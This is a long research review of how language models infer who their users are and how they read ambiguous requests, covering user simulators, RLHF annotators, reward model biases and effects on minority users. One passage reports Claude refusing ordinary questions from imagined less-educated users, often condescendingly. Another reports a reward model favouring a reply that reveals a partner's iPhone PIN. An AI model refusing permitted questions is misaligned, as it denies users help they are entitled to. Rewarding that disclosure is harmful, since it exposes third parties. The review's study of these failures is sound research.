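All these conversations contained clues, as the messages in Kwon's experiment did, so the probes couldn't isolate a prior. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) came closer by using 212 everyday questions that gave no sign of who was asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They told 18 tuned models to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education, and counted every guess as a mistake.

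GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed the writer's demographics almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined to guess. Qwen2.5-72B guessed the writer's education for more than 95% of the questions but seldom guessed gender or race. When the models guessed, they usually described the writer as male, white, urban, high-status and highly educated.

These guesses reveal a default user but, like uniform answers to the football question, reveal little about probabilities. Some defaults may be accurate, since most Americans live in urban areas. A model that declines to guess may still have a default user. When Panda and colleagues added a prompt encouraging the models to abstain, nearly all the guesses about gender and race disappeared, although the models hadn't changed.

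Asking a model to guess a user's gender might also lead it to make an assumption it wouldn't make when just answering a question. To check, Panda and colleagues compared three models' ordinary answers with answers written for a user described as a man or a woman. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini had guessed male, for example, its ordinary answers were on average 0.93 away from the answers for a man and 0.96 away from those for a woman. The topic could explain this difference, because a model that associates a subject with men may change its answer more when told the user is a woman, even if it had assumed nothing before.

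### The missing base models

The studies of user attributes by Chen, Neplenbroek, Panda, Holmov and their colleagues tested tuned models without comparing them with their base versions, so they can't show that tuning created a representation of the user or of a default user. Panda and colleagues attribute the models' guesses to population patterns learned in pretraining, but they didn't test this. In Kwon's study, the closest to such a comparison, probes detected whether people wanted recognition or criticism about as well in base models as in tuned ones. This makes pretraining a plausible source for representations of the other attributes.

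Holmov and colleagues found that the three models they studied, all from different developers, arranged information about users in similar ways. Similar web text in pretraining or similar tuning data could explain this. Running the miso soup conversations through a base model and its tuned version would help to separate these explanations.

Researchers could then look for the parts of the network that differ. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a method for tracing which neurons lead a model to guess that a user who mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym is male. The paper leaves further study of these neurons to future work.

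### Assistants in the user's role

*Flipping the Dialogue* instead has models write the user's messages. It gives GPT-4o and other assistants a general description of a user's goal and tells them to write as that user would, with advice such as spreading information over several messages. It compares these assistants with UserLM-8b, a model trained for the paper on the users' side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection.

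| | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector's average "human" score | 90% | 80% | 3% |
| Stayed in the user's role | – | 94% | 39% |
| Kept to the original goal | – | 95% | 71% |

To test whether a model stayed in its role as a user, the researchers had it ask a quiz question. The assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. A user who wanted to find out would have no answer to give, but GPT-4o supplied one about 60% of the time.

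These differences affected how capable an assistant appeared. As the assistant on math and programming tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

The paper also compares how well base and tuned models predict real users' messages. The table converts the paper's WildChat results into the typical probability a model gave each token the user wrote.

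| Model | Without the user's goal | With the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 17.9% | 23.1% |

Instruction-tuned Llama predicted users better than base Llama, but this may be because the base models struggled with the chat format. Without the goal, a 1B base model reached 2.7%, well above the 8B base model, and the larger model is unlikely to know less about people. And after training on users' messages, models that had started from a base version did better than those that had started from an instruction-tuned one.

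A successor, UserLM-2.0, appeared in October 2026. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026, *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*) trained it with reinforcement learning to convey the user's goals and to fool a classifier trained to distinguish its messages from real ones. They retrained the classifier every 25 steps because a fixed one was easy to exploit. They counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the user's goals, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and fooled at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8b and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the prompted assistants. For real conversations, the figure was 80.2%. Unlike UserLM-8b, the new model started from an instruction-tuned version of Llama, so instruction tuning doesn't prevent a model from learning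 to play a user.

### Why a poor performance may mean little

Instruction tuning usually leaves the user's words out of the training loss, so assistants are trained to write only their own side of a conversation. A model may therefore know what users want and still imitate them poorly. GPT-5.6-Sol's results fit this explanation, because it conveyed about 80% of the users' goals but sounded natural in only 10% of conversations.

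In both studies the researchers also told the model what the user wanted, so their tests measured how people express a goal, not which goals are common or what people usually mean by an ambiguous request. A fairer test would leave the assistant in its own role, show it the opening message of a real conversation, offer two readings of that message, and check its choice against what the user said later.

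Still, one difference between real and simulated users goes beyond style. In shorter conversations, real users revealed 56% of their goals in the first message, while two assistants prompted to act as users revealed 70% and 77%. A model that expected users to state nearly everything at the start might treat a missing detail as one the user didn't care about. The assistants may equally have revealed more just because they are thorough in their usual role.

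Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the realism of simulated users matters for training an assistant. They trained copies of a small tuned assistant with reinforcement learning against different simulated users. All the simulators came from the same tuned model. Some were only instructed to play a user, and another was trained further on real users' messages. The AI judges that scored the conversations were given the simulated user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it.

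In a study with 283 people, the copy trained against a role-playing model did no better than the original assistant, winning 51% of comparisons. The copy trained against the simulator fitted to real messages won 58%. A larger simulator helped only when it had been trained on real messages. On a benchmark of real requests, theantage of the second copy over the first was largest in creative writing, at 13 percentage points, and there was no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Real users' messages evidently contain something useful that a tuned model doesn't supply when told to act like a user. The benefit could come from knowledge of what people want, or just from practice with the way they write.

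A simulator of this kind could also help measure a prior over intent. Researchers could specify which sport the user has in mind and estimate how often each group of football askers writes "colour". To estimate the 70/30 split, they could run the simulator without a goal, collect conversations that open with the football question, and count how many are about each sport, judging by the later messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* includes models trained without stated goals, so the experiment is feasible. The results would describe the people in WildChat, who come from 192 countries but all chose to use a chatbot.

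## Whose judgments the training data carries

Preference data depends on the people who compare the answers and on the researchers who tell them how to judge. A tuned model's default reading of a request could follow the annotators' own usage, the researchers' instructions, or its pretraining text.

### The InstructGPT annotators

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They selected people partly for agreeing with the researchers about which responses were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

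The nationality figures are consistent with 18 respondents, three of them American and one Canadian. If those four took "football" to mean the North American game and the other 14 took it to mean soccer, only 22% of the group would interpret the word as 70% of users do in the running example.

OpenAI's instructions to annotators for the final evaluations asked for sensitivity to international usage, and gave the example that "football" shouldn't mean American football. Annotators who followed this instruction would have marked down an answer about the NFL wherever they lived. The instructions changed during the project, so this one may not have applied to the training data. But it shows that researchers can set a default reading themselves, and when they do, we can't infer much about that default from the annotators' nationalities.

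The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To test whether a reward model could predict the choices of people it hadn't learned from, Ouyang and colleagues split these annotators into five groups and trained each model on four of the groups. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

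Both figures are close to the limit set by annotator disagreement. With 72.6% agreement, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right only 73% to 84% of the time. It would be right 73% of the time if annotators were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if every comparison split about 84 to 16.

The small drop from 72.4% to 69.6% is good evidence that the annotators had similar preferences, but it is little evidence about other people's preferences. The group left out had passed the same screening as the others. OpenAI also recruited some annotators without screening them. These annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, but they came from the same two companies and did the same paid work. The test would therefore not detect a misreading that all the annotators shared.

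### What developers have disclosed since

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), part of a series that scores AI companies on disclosure, says that every company assessed in 2023 was opaque about the labour behind its data. In the 2024 edition, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. If a model made the judgments instead, as GPT-4o did for Tülu 3, a list of human annotators would omit the main source of those judgments.

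Public datasets are only somewhat more informative. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 115 annotators behind the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic collected in 2022. The data has one annotator per prompt and doesn't show which annotator made which choice, so nobody can use it to compare groups of annotators.

### Asking more people

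*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models. All the participants spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

The participants in Kirk and colleagues' study rated responses to prompts they had written themselves, so unlike OpenAI's annotators, they knew what the writer meant. But the researchers asked for two thirds of the conversations to be about values or controversial subjects, where people tend to disagree about the answer even if the question is clear.

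Preferences differed by region. Of the 21 models, one ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Individual preferences also differed, even among people who asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists. When participants chose between the most popular model among US participants and three others selected at random, they preferred the popular model 45% of the time, whereas random choice would give 25%.

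Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everyone in the United States. All-white panels chose models that gave the population slightly higher average satisfaction than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white people were worse off.

Unlike the AI judge behind UltraFeedback, PRISM participants gave higher scores to responses that ended with a question mark. But Kirk and colleagues' example is "Would you like to know more?", which doesn't clarify what the user means. Together, all the features they examined explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

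Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers prepared three responses to reflect different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone struggling with a loss. The fourth was an ordinary response from a Llama model. In all five countries, average preferences were near the middle but individuals varied widely. A model could therefore infer little from someone's country about which values that person wants in an answer.

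The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models nearly always favoured secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the range the models covered. The main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama response, so it may overstate how poorly the models match people's preferences.

### Choices that annotators never see

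A wider pool of annotators helps only if the responses they compare differ enough. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four responses sampled from a model reflected traditional values, or none reflected an emphasis on security. An annotator who wanted such a response could not express that preference.

The football question has the same problem. If a model answers about American football 70% of the time, four sampled responses will include both sports in 75% of cases (1 − 0.7⁴ − 0.3⁴). At 95% the figure is 19%, and at 99% it is 4%. Once a model has a strong default, annotators seldom see an alternative they could prefer, wherever they come from. Further rounds of training on the model's own responses would mostly teach it which answers about American football annotators prefer.

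Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested the effect of varied responses by using PRISM's prompts to train Llama models towards each of four sets of values, with a GPT-4o judge choosing the responses that fitted. Models trained on ordinary sampled responses beat the originals on the chosen values only about half of the time. The win rate rose to around 70% to 90% when the researchers asked one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" and trained on those.

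They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people's judgments of the same prompt differ.

The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour. A cheaper option is to have a language model judge responses as if it belonged to a particular group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this on three English tasks and found that it helped the groups that model judges already favoured and harmed the rest. By contrast, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models' agreement with annotators depended mainly on how much people disagreed about an item, and less on the annotators' demographic group. Both results count against using models to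 judge ambiguous requests, because models do worst where people disagree and telling them whom to represent doesn't reliably help.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to survey questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. In a separate comparison with PRISM participants, the closest model scored 0.930 and the furthest 0.732, where 1 means a perfect match.

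The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the groups similarly. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed most about income groups (0.91) and hardly at all about citizenship (0.05). The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Adding information about a group to the prompt didn't remove the bias.

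This is weak evidence about whose opinions the models had learned. Suppose a reward model scores both answers to a question equally, which gives a 50/50 split. It will match a group that divides 55/45 better than one that divides 80/20, although it hasn't learned an opinion from either. The best-matching groups could therefore be those whose members disagree most. If other developers' annotators were as highly educated as OpenAI's, the models also don't seem to have copied their annotators' opinions.

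In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, and on what they call White Mainstream English. For most tests, they used a program to translate 1,843 existing prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, into African American Language. The last three rows of the table give effect sizes, which are differences between scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Positive values here favour mainstream English.

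| Test | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy on African American Language | 1 to 7 points |
| Preference for mainstream text, machine-translated pairs | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Preference for mainstream text, human-written pairs | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Preference for mainstream replies to prompts in African American Language | 0.34 to 0.85 |

Accuracy fell by four points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a reward model correctly scored a refusal higher when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the response that gave the number higher. The two users wanted the same thing, but training an assistant on these scores would teach it to treat them differently.

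It is less clear that reward models generally score African American Language lower. On text written by people, 11 of the 17 models gave the African American Language version higher scores. Machine translation can produce odd spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload", and reward models may have penalised those. But the human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they were mostly social media posts with no prompt, unlike anything in ordinary preference data. A preference for replies in mainstream English isn't necessarily a mistake. In a study cited by Mire and colleagues, speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

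### Annotators or pretraining

Mire and colleagues suggest two sources for the bias. Preference datasets contain little African American Language, and models may already have learned prejudices against it in pretraining. A reward model normally starts as a pretrained language model, so it has associations before it is trained on any comparisons.

Researchers can separate the annotators' influence from the base model's by training different base models on the same comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which reward models started from different base models but had identical data and training settings. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, which showed what kinds of words it favoured. The values they favoured depended on the base model, and the differences persisted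 through preference training. Because the reward models all learned from the same annotators, the annotators' judgments can't explain these differences. The researchers traced differences between reward models built on Llama and Gemma to probabilities in the base models.

In the training experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, the starting models and prompts stayed the same while the judge's preferences changed. The tuned models moved towards whichever values the judge preferred, provided the responses were varied enough, so judgments do affect what a model learns. But the GPT-4o judge applied one value throughout, and a group of real annotators would be much less uniform.

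The two experiments suggest that a reward model keeps its pretrained associations where the comparisons provide little training signal to change them. If no comparison pairs a soccer answer with an American football answer, the reward model's preference between them will come mostly from its base model and from comparisons on other subjects. But neither experiment tested interpretations of ambiguous requests.

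### Ratings that change from one day to the next

This assumes that annotators have preferences for a model to learn. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the results.

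In PRISM, one participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to identical or very similar items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, cites a similar figure, about 25%, across four language tasks.

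These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by hiring from different groups.

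Removing inconsistent annotators may also introduce a bias. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent, because they can't give very different ratings to two similar prompts. This could explain some of the link between consistency and harsh ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Consistency checks don't show whether an annotator interpreted an ambiguous request as the user meant it. An annotator who always takes "football" to mean soccer will pass every check, even if the user meant the NFL. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so researchers would have to ask annotators how they understood the question to detect the difference.

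### What annotators are for

Whether a developer needs a representative group of annotators depends on what their judgments are supposed to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities:

- *Extension*: annotators apply the designers' judgments to cases that the designers have no time to consider themselves.
- *Evidence*: annotators provide information about something, either a fact or what a community thinks.
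- *Authority*: annotators decide how the system should behave, as a jury or a small legislature might, because they represent the public.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The football instruction fits this description. If the aim is to reproduce what the researchers would say, an annotator who disagrees with them is wrong, and a more representative group of annotators would be no better.

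What a user meant is a fact about that user, so the evidence account fits best when the task is to read intent. The user is the best source for that fact, and PRISM's design has the advantage of asking users themselves. If developers have to rely on other people's judgments, those people should be representative of the users who send the requests.

Coyne also distinguishes diversity from representation. A diverse group of annotators helps to find the possible readings, since one annotator from Lagos may be enough to point out that "football" could mean soccer. To estimate what share of askers mean soccer, a developer needs a fairly large, representative sample. With 40 randomly chosen askers, an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

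The instructions and quality checks would also have to change. Asking annotators "What would you mean if you typed this?" would preserve the minority reading, which asking for the most likely intent can erase. Coyne adds that agreement between annotators is a poor measure of quality when the aim is to learn how a community divides, and that developers should keep the percentage for each answer instead of the majority's answer.

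By this standard, selecting annotators who agree with the researchers is a mistake. Annotators marked as ambiguous about 8% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. If the screening test had a similar share, someone who always read such prompts differently from the researchers could lose up to eight percentage points of agreement, enough to drop a score of 80% below the cutoff.

Authority matters less here, because even a fully representative panel can't change the fact that a user meant soccer. A panel could decide what an assistant should do when it can't tell which sport a user means, such as whether most users should have to read an extra sentence so that a minority gets an answer about the right one.

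### Do groups read the same request differently?

Most research on annotators measures their opinions, values or attitudes to a dialect. There seems to be little work on whether groups of annotators understand the same ambiguous request differently. Without that evidence, we can't say whose usage a model's default interpretation reflects.

Annotators sometimes disagree because a request has more than one meaning. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, starting from 100 examples in each. One cause is that the prompt leaves something out and the two responses answer different, equally valid readings of it. But this finding doesn't show whether people from the same country or background tend to choose the same reading.

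Studies of other labelling tasks give mixed evidence on whether annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. *Beyond Consensus* describes a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators, presumably because they knew how people there used the words. It also reports that demographics don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

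Findings about annotators' values may be a poor guide to what they mean by a word. Two Americans can disagree about religion and still call the same game football, because people who talk to each other need to share word meanings. Suppose 95% of annotators in one country take "football" to mean the American game, and 5% do in another. Two people from the same country will then agree about 90% of the time, and two from different countries less than 10% of the time. If the countries instead divide 55/45 and 45/55 on a question of values, two people from the same country will agree 50.5% of the time, and two from different countries 49.5%. A developer who concluded from surveys of values that nationality hardly matters could therefore be badly wrong about vocabulary.

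Community Alignment may already contain useful evidence. Researchers could search its 2,582 shared prompts for ambiguous ones and compare agreement within and between groups. Annotators explained their choice for 44% of all its comparisons, which might show whether they read the prompt differently or just had different tastes. Ten people are too few to measure a split on one prompt, but pooling many ambiguous prompts could show whether groups differ. Translation complicates comparisons between countries, because an Italian version of the football question would probably use "calcio", which would remove the ambiguity. A cleaner test would give the same English requests to people in countries such as the United States, India and Nigeria, and ask each person what they would have meant before showing them any answers.

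## What default readings do to users outside the majority

Some users will mean something other than the default reading, whichever group's usage it follows. An error rate measures how often an assistant misreads people, but not whether it repeatedly misreads the same people.

Suppose 100 users each ask an assistant 10 ambiguous questions. For every question, 80 of the users intend the common reading and 20 intend another. An assistant that always assumes the common reading gets 200 of the 1,000 questions wrong. No fixed default would produce fewer errors, since always assuming the other reading would produce 800.

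If 100 users ask the same ten questions, an assistant's default reading might be wrong for 20 of them on each question. If those 20 are different people each time, the errors can spread out evenly, so that the assistant misreads each user twice. But if the meaning of all ten questions depends on where the user lives, the assistant may misread the same 20 people every time and never misread anyone else. If errors fell at random, the chance of a particular user being misread on all ten questions would be about one in ten million.

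The average error rate is 20% in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the average can't tell them apart. If the 20 people give up on the assistant, the error rate in the usage records even drops to zero, because the default is right for everyone who is left.

Suppose 80 of 100 users mean the common reading of a request, 20 mean another, and each user makes the request ten times. An assistant that always picks the common reading would misread the 20 every time, making 200 errors in total. Varying its answers at random wouldn't help those users much. If it picked the common reading 80% of the time, it would misread each of them about eight times instead of ten, but it would also misread each of the other 80 about twice, raising the total to about 320. Remembering corrections would work much better. If each of the 20 had to correct the assistant only once, the total would fall to 20.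 Memory helps because the errors keep affecting the same people, so one correction indicates what that person will mean next time.

### Whose rules an answer follows

A user's country could easily produce this pattern, because it affects the answers to questions about tax, health care, employment and much else. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. Four models came from American developers and three from Chinese ones. Each model answered every prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese, under three sets of instructions, which produced 2,520 answers in total. A bilingual annotator who didn't know which model had written an answer recorded whose rules it described.

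The table pools the results for all seven models.

| Prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single jurisdiction | Several compared | None in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instructions | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Chinese, no instructions | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| English, told to give one answer | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, told to give one answer | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

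When the prompt was in English, the models usually avoided choosing a country unless they were instructed to give a single answer. The 74.5% figure for US rules comes only from prompts with that instruction, so it shows which country the models favour when they have to choose, but overstates how often an ordinary user would get an answer about the wrong country. When the prompt was in Chinese, about half of the answers assumed China, with or without the instruction.

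The language of the prompt shifted all seven models in the same direction. When told to give one answer to an English prompt, the Chinese developers' models chose US rules 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American developers' models. If the default followed the developer's country, the American models would have chosen US rules more often than the Chinese ones. The result fits a default learned from English text, much of which comes from the United States, but Wang and Suresh say they can't separate the effects of pretraining, human feedback, translation and hidden instructions added by the companies that run the models.

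The language someone writes in is evidence of where they live, just as "colour" was evidence about the football question, so it's reasonable for a model to use it. But someone who has moved from China to Germany and still prefers to write in Chinese will give the assistant the same misleading clue in every conversation.

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) also tested questions whose answers depend on location, such as a request for reliable mobile phone carriers. When the models had no information about the user, more than half of their answers assumed a Western setting, and few assumed a non-Western one. The next table shows how often the answers suited the imaginary user's country. For the middle column, the prompt included an earlier conversation that revealed the country indirectly.

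| Model | No information | Revealing conversation | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11.2% | 82.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.6% | 73.3% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.3% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 79.5% | 100% |

The first column depends on which countries the researchers gave their imaginary users, so it isn't an error rate for real users. The other two show that these models can adapt to the user's country when they know it, and often when they only have hints. But they sometimes miss fairly strong hints. One imaginary user had discussed the *Dictionary of Canadian Biography* and the idea of volunteering "here", but when this user asked for the best law school in the country, GPT-5.4-mini named Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

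### When the default matches the user base

Neither audit can show how often these assumptions are wrong in practice, because neither had data on who asks such questions. A US default might suit most customers of an American company, but a default learned from training text can easily be wrong for users, because they are not the people who wrote that text. For example, if a company doesn't offer its assistant in mainland China, many of the people who write to it in Chinese will live elsewhere, and a default that was accurate for the people who wrote Chinese web pages will be wrong for them.

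The most common reading may also be wrong for most people. Suppose 40% of those who ask an income tax question in English live in the United States, and no other country accounts for more than 15%. The United States is the best single guess, but it is wrong for 60% of them. An answer to the football question could cover both readings in a sentence or two, but an answer about income tax can't cover every country. By the earlier rule for clarifying questions, asking is better than guessing here as long as the question burdens the user less than 60% as much as a wrong answer would. Typing "Canada" takes a second, whereas filing a tax return under another country's rules could be expensive. Wang and Suresh cite a magazine report that, during the 2026 tax season, accountants were correcting AI guidance that had applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers.

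They recommend that assistants either ask for the user's location or begin the answer by saying which country it covers. They also warn that frequent questions could burden newcomers, who may not yet know the terms needed to reply.

Even an accurate default can disadvantage the users it doesn't fit. Suppose 95 of every 100 users intend the default reading. With the values used for the football question, the default answer is worth 10 to each of those 95 users and nothing to the other five, for a total of 950. An answer that covers both readings is worth 9 to everyone, for a total of 900. A developer who wants the highest total will choose the default for this and every similar question. If the same five people are always the exception, they get nothing from any of these answers, while the other 95 each avoid reading an extra sentence per answer. The developer can't determine whether that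 is fair by collecting better data on what users mean.

### Misreading a request and answering it less well

An assistant can give a user a poor answer because it misunderstood the request, or because it understood it and still answered badly. A more accurate prior over intent, or a clarifying question, can help only with the first problem. Research on users with less formal education or less fluent English has mostly measured the second.

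*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now very old, by placing short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The pattern was weaker on science questions, and GPT-4's small losses there could have been due to chance.

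Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions when the user was a non-native speaker with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal, it said the terminology seemed to be "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, but in less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users.

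Each question was multiple-choice with one correct answer, so these results aren't evidence that the models misread an ambiguous request. The refusals do suggest a mistaken assumption about the person, since someone who asks a technical question presumably wants the answer, wherever they live. The biographies may have exaggerated the effect, because language models wrote many of them and few people introduce themselves to an assistant that way.

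In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the wording of the request instead. They started with real requests to chatbots in Chinese, most often for help with writing. A language model translated each one into English several times, with different levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. In one request, the user needs a reply to a foreign friend's email. One of the least fluent versions contains "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", while in the most fluent version the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". The full dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 prompts, and 34 open models answered a sample of 5,000.

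Zhou and colleagues rated each prompt's fluency on a four-point scale for each aspect, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The analysis covered four aspects, leaving out organisation because it overlapped too much with the others. Each additional point on an aspect was associated with an answer score 0.04 to 0.14 higher. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 higher. If the aspects' effects are linear and add up, answers to prompts with the highest rating on all four would score roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than answers to prompts with the lowest.

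These scores mix the two problems. The judge saw a good translation of the original request, so it would have marked down an answer to a misunderstood prompt, but also a thin answer to a prompt the model had understood. Some prompts may have lost information that no model could recover, since people who checked 100 of the translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. The less fluent English also came from a model and may differ from what learners write. FABLE is therefore good evidence of a gap in answer quality when the meaning stays roughly the same, and weak evidence about misreading. (Earlier work on reward models suggests that training could contribute to such gaps, because the models judged responses less accurately when the prompt was in African American Language.)

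Another of Zhou and colleagues' results may involve a default reading. The models rarely copied a user's spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but in a separate test of three models, prompts with weaker organisation or more limited vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses. The models may have assumed that users wanted answers in the style of their prompts. That is a sensible guess for someone who needs an explanation in simple English, but a bad one for someone who wants help with a formal email because they find formal English difficult. Researchers could test this by stating in each prompt who will read the email. If the gap in organisation and vocabulary then closed, a wrong assumption about the desired style would be the likely cause.

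### Ignoring a difference and presuming one

When a user differs from most others, an assistant may ignore the difference or make the opposite error of treating the user as a typical member of some group. Two studies of autistic people show why avoiding one error can lead to the other.

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) analysed 3,984 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that discussed both ChatGPT and autism, concentrating on first-person accounts from people who identified themselves as autistic. One person described typing "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and reported that the answer helped. The writer didn't specify what was overwhelming or what kind of help they wanted, but "I'm autistic" makes some explanations, such as noise and crowds, more likely than they would be for another swimmer. An assistant that ignored those words to avoid stereotyping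 would have missed the most useful clue in the message.

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested what models advise when told that a user is autistic. They wrote dilemmas based on 12 common stereotypes of autistic people and had models produce variations of each. They then collected 345,000 answers from six models, most of which now have successors. Each dilemma asked the model to choose between two actions, such as joining colleagues for drinks after a tiring day or going home to rest. Some versions of the prompt said that the user was autistic, and others didn't mention autism.

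Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The models more often told autistic users to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and dates. The largest change was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which advised declining social invitations 74.4% of the time when the user was autistic and 15.5% otherwise. Across the six models, this advice became about 2.4 times as common.

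Claude's odds of advising the user to decline rose by a factor of about 16. This could have happened without Claude treating autism as extremely strong evidence of wanting to stay at home, because a small change in a model's estimate can reverse its advice when the two options are nearly balanced.

To test whether stereotypes explained the changes in advice, Wohn and colleagues also stated the stereotypical traits directly, as in "I have poor social skills". They then checked whether mentioning a trait changed the advice most in the same dilemmas as mentioning autism. The correlation averaged between 0.01 and 0.33, depending on the model. Stereotypes therefore explain only part of the effect, and a general tendency towards caution may explain some of the rest.

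The experiment has no correct answers, so it can't show how much the advice should have changed. The 11 autistic adults interviewed didn't agree on a standard either. One was furious at advice against asking someone out, while another thought it made sense in that scenario. A third welcomed the caution because being pushed into things could lead to burnout. A fourth objected that "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Most of those interviewed would still tell an assistant about their autism when asking for advice about other people.

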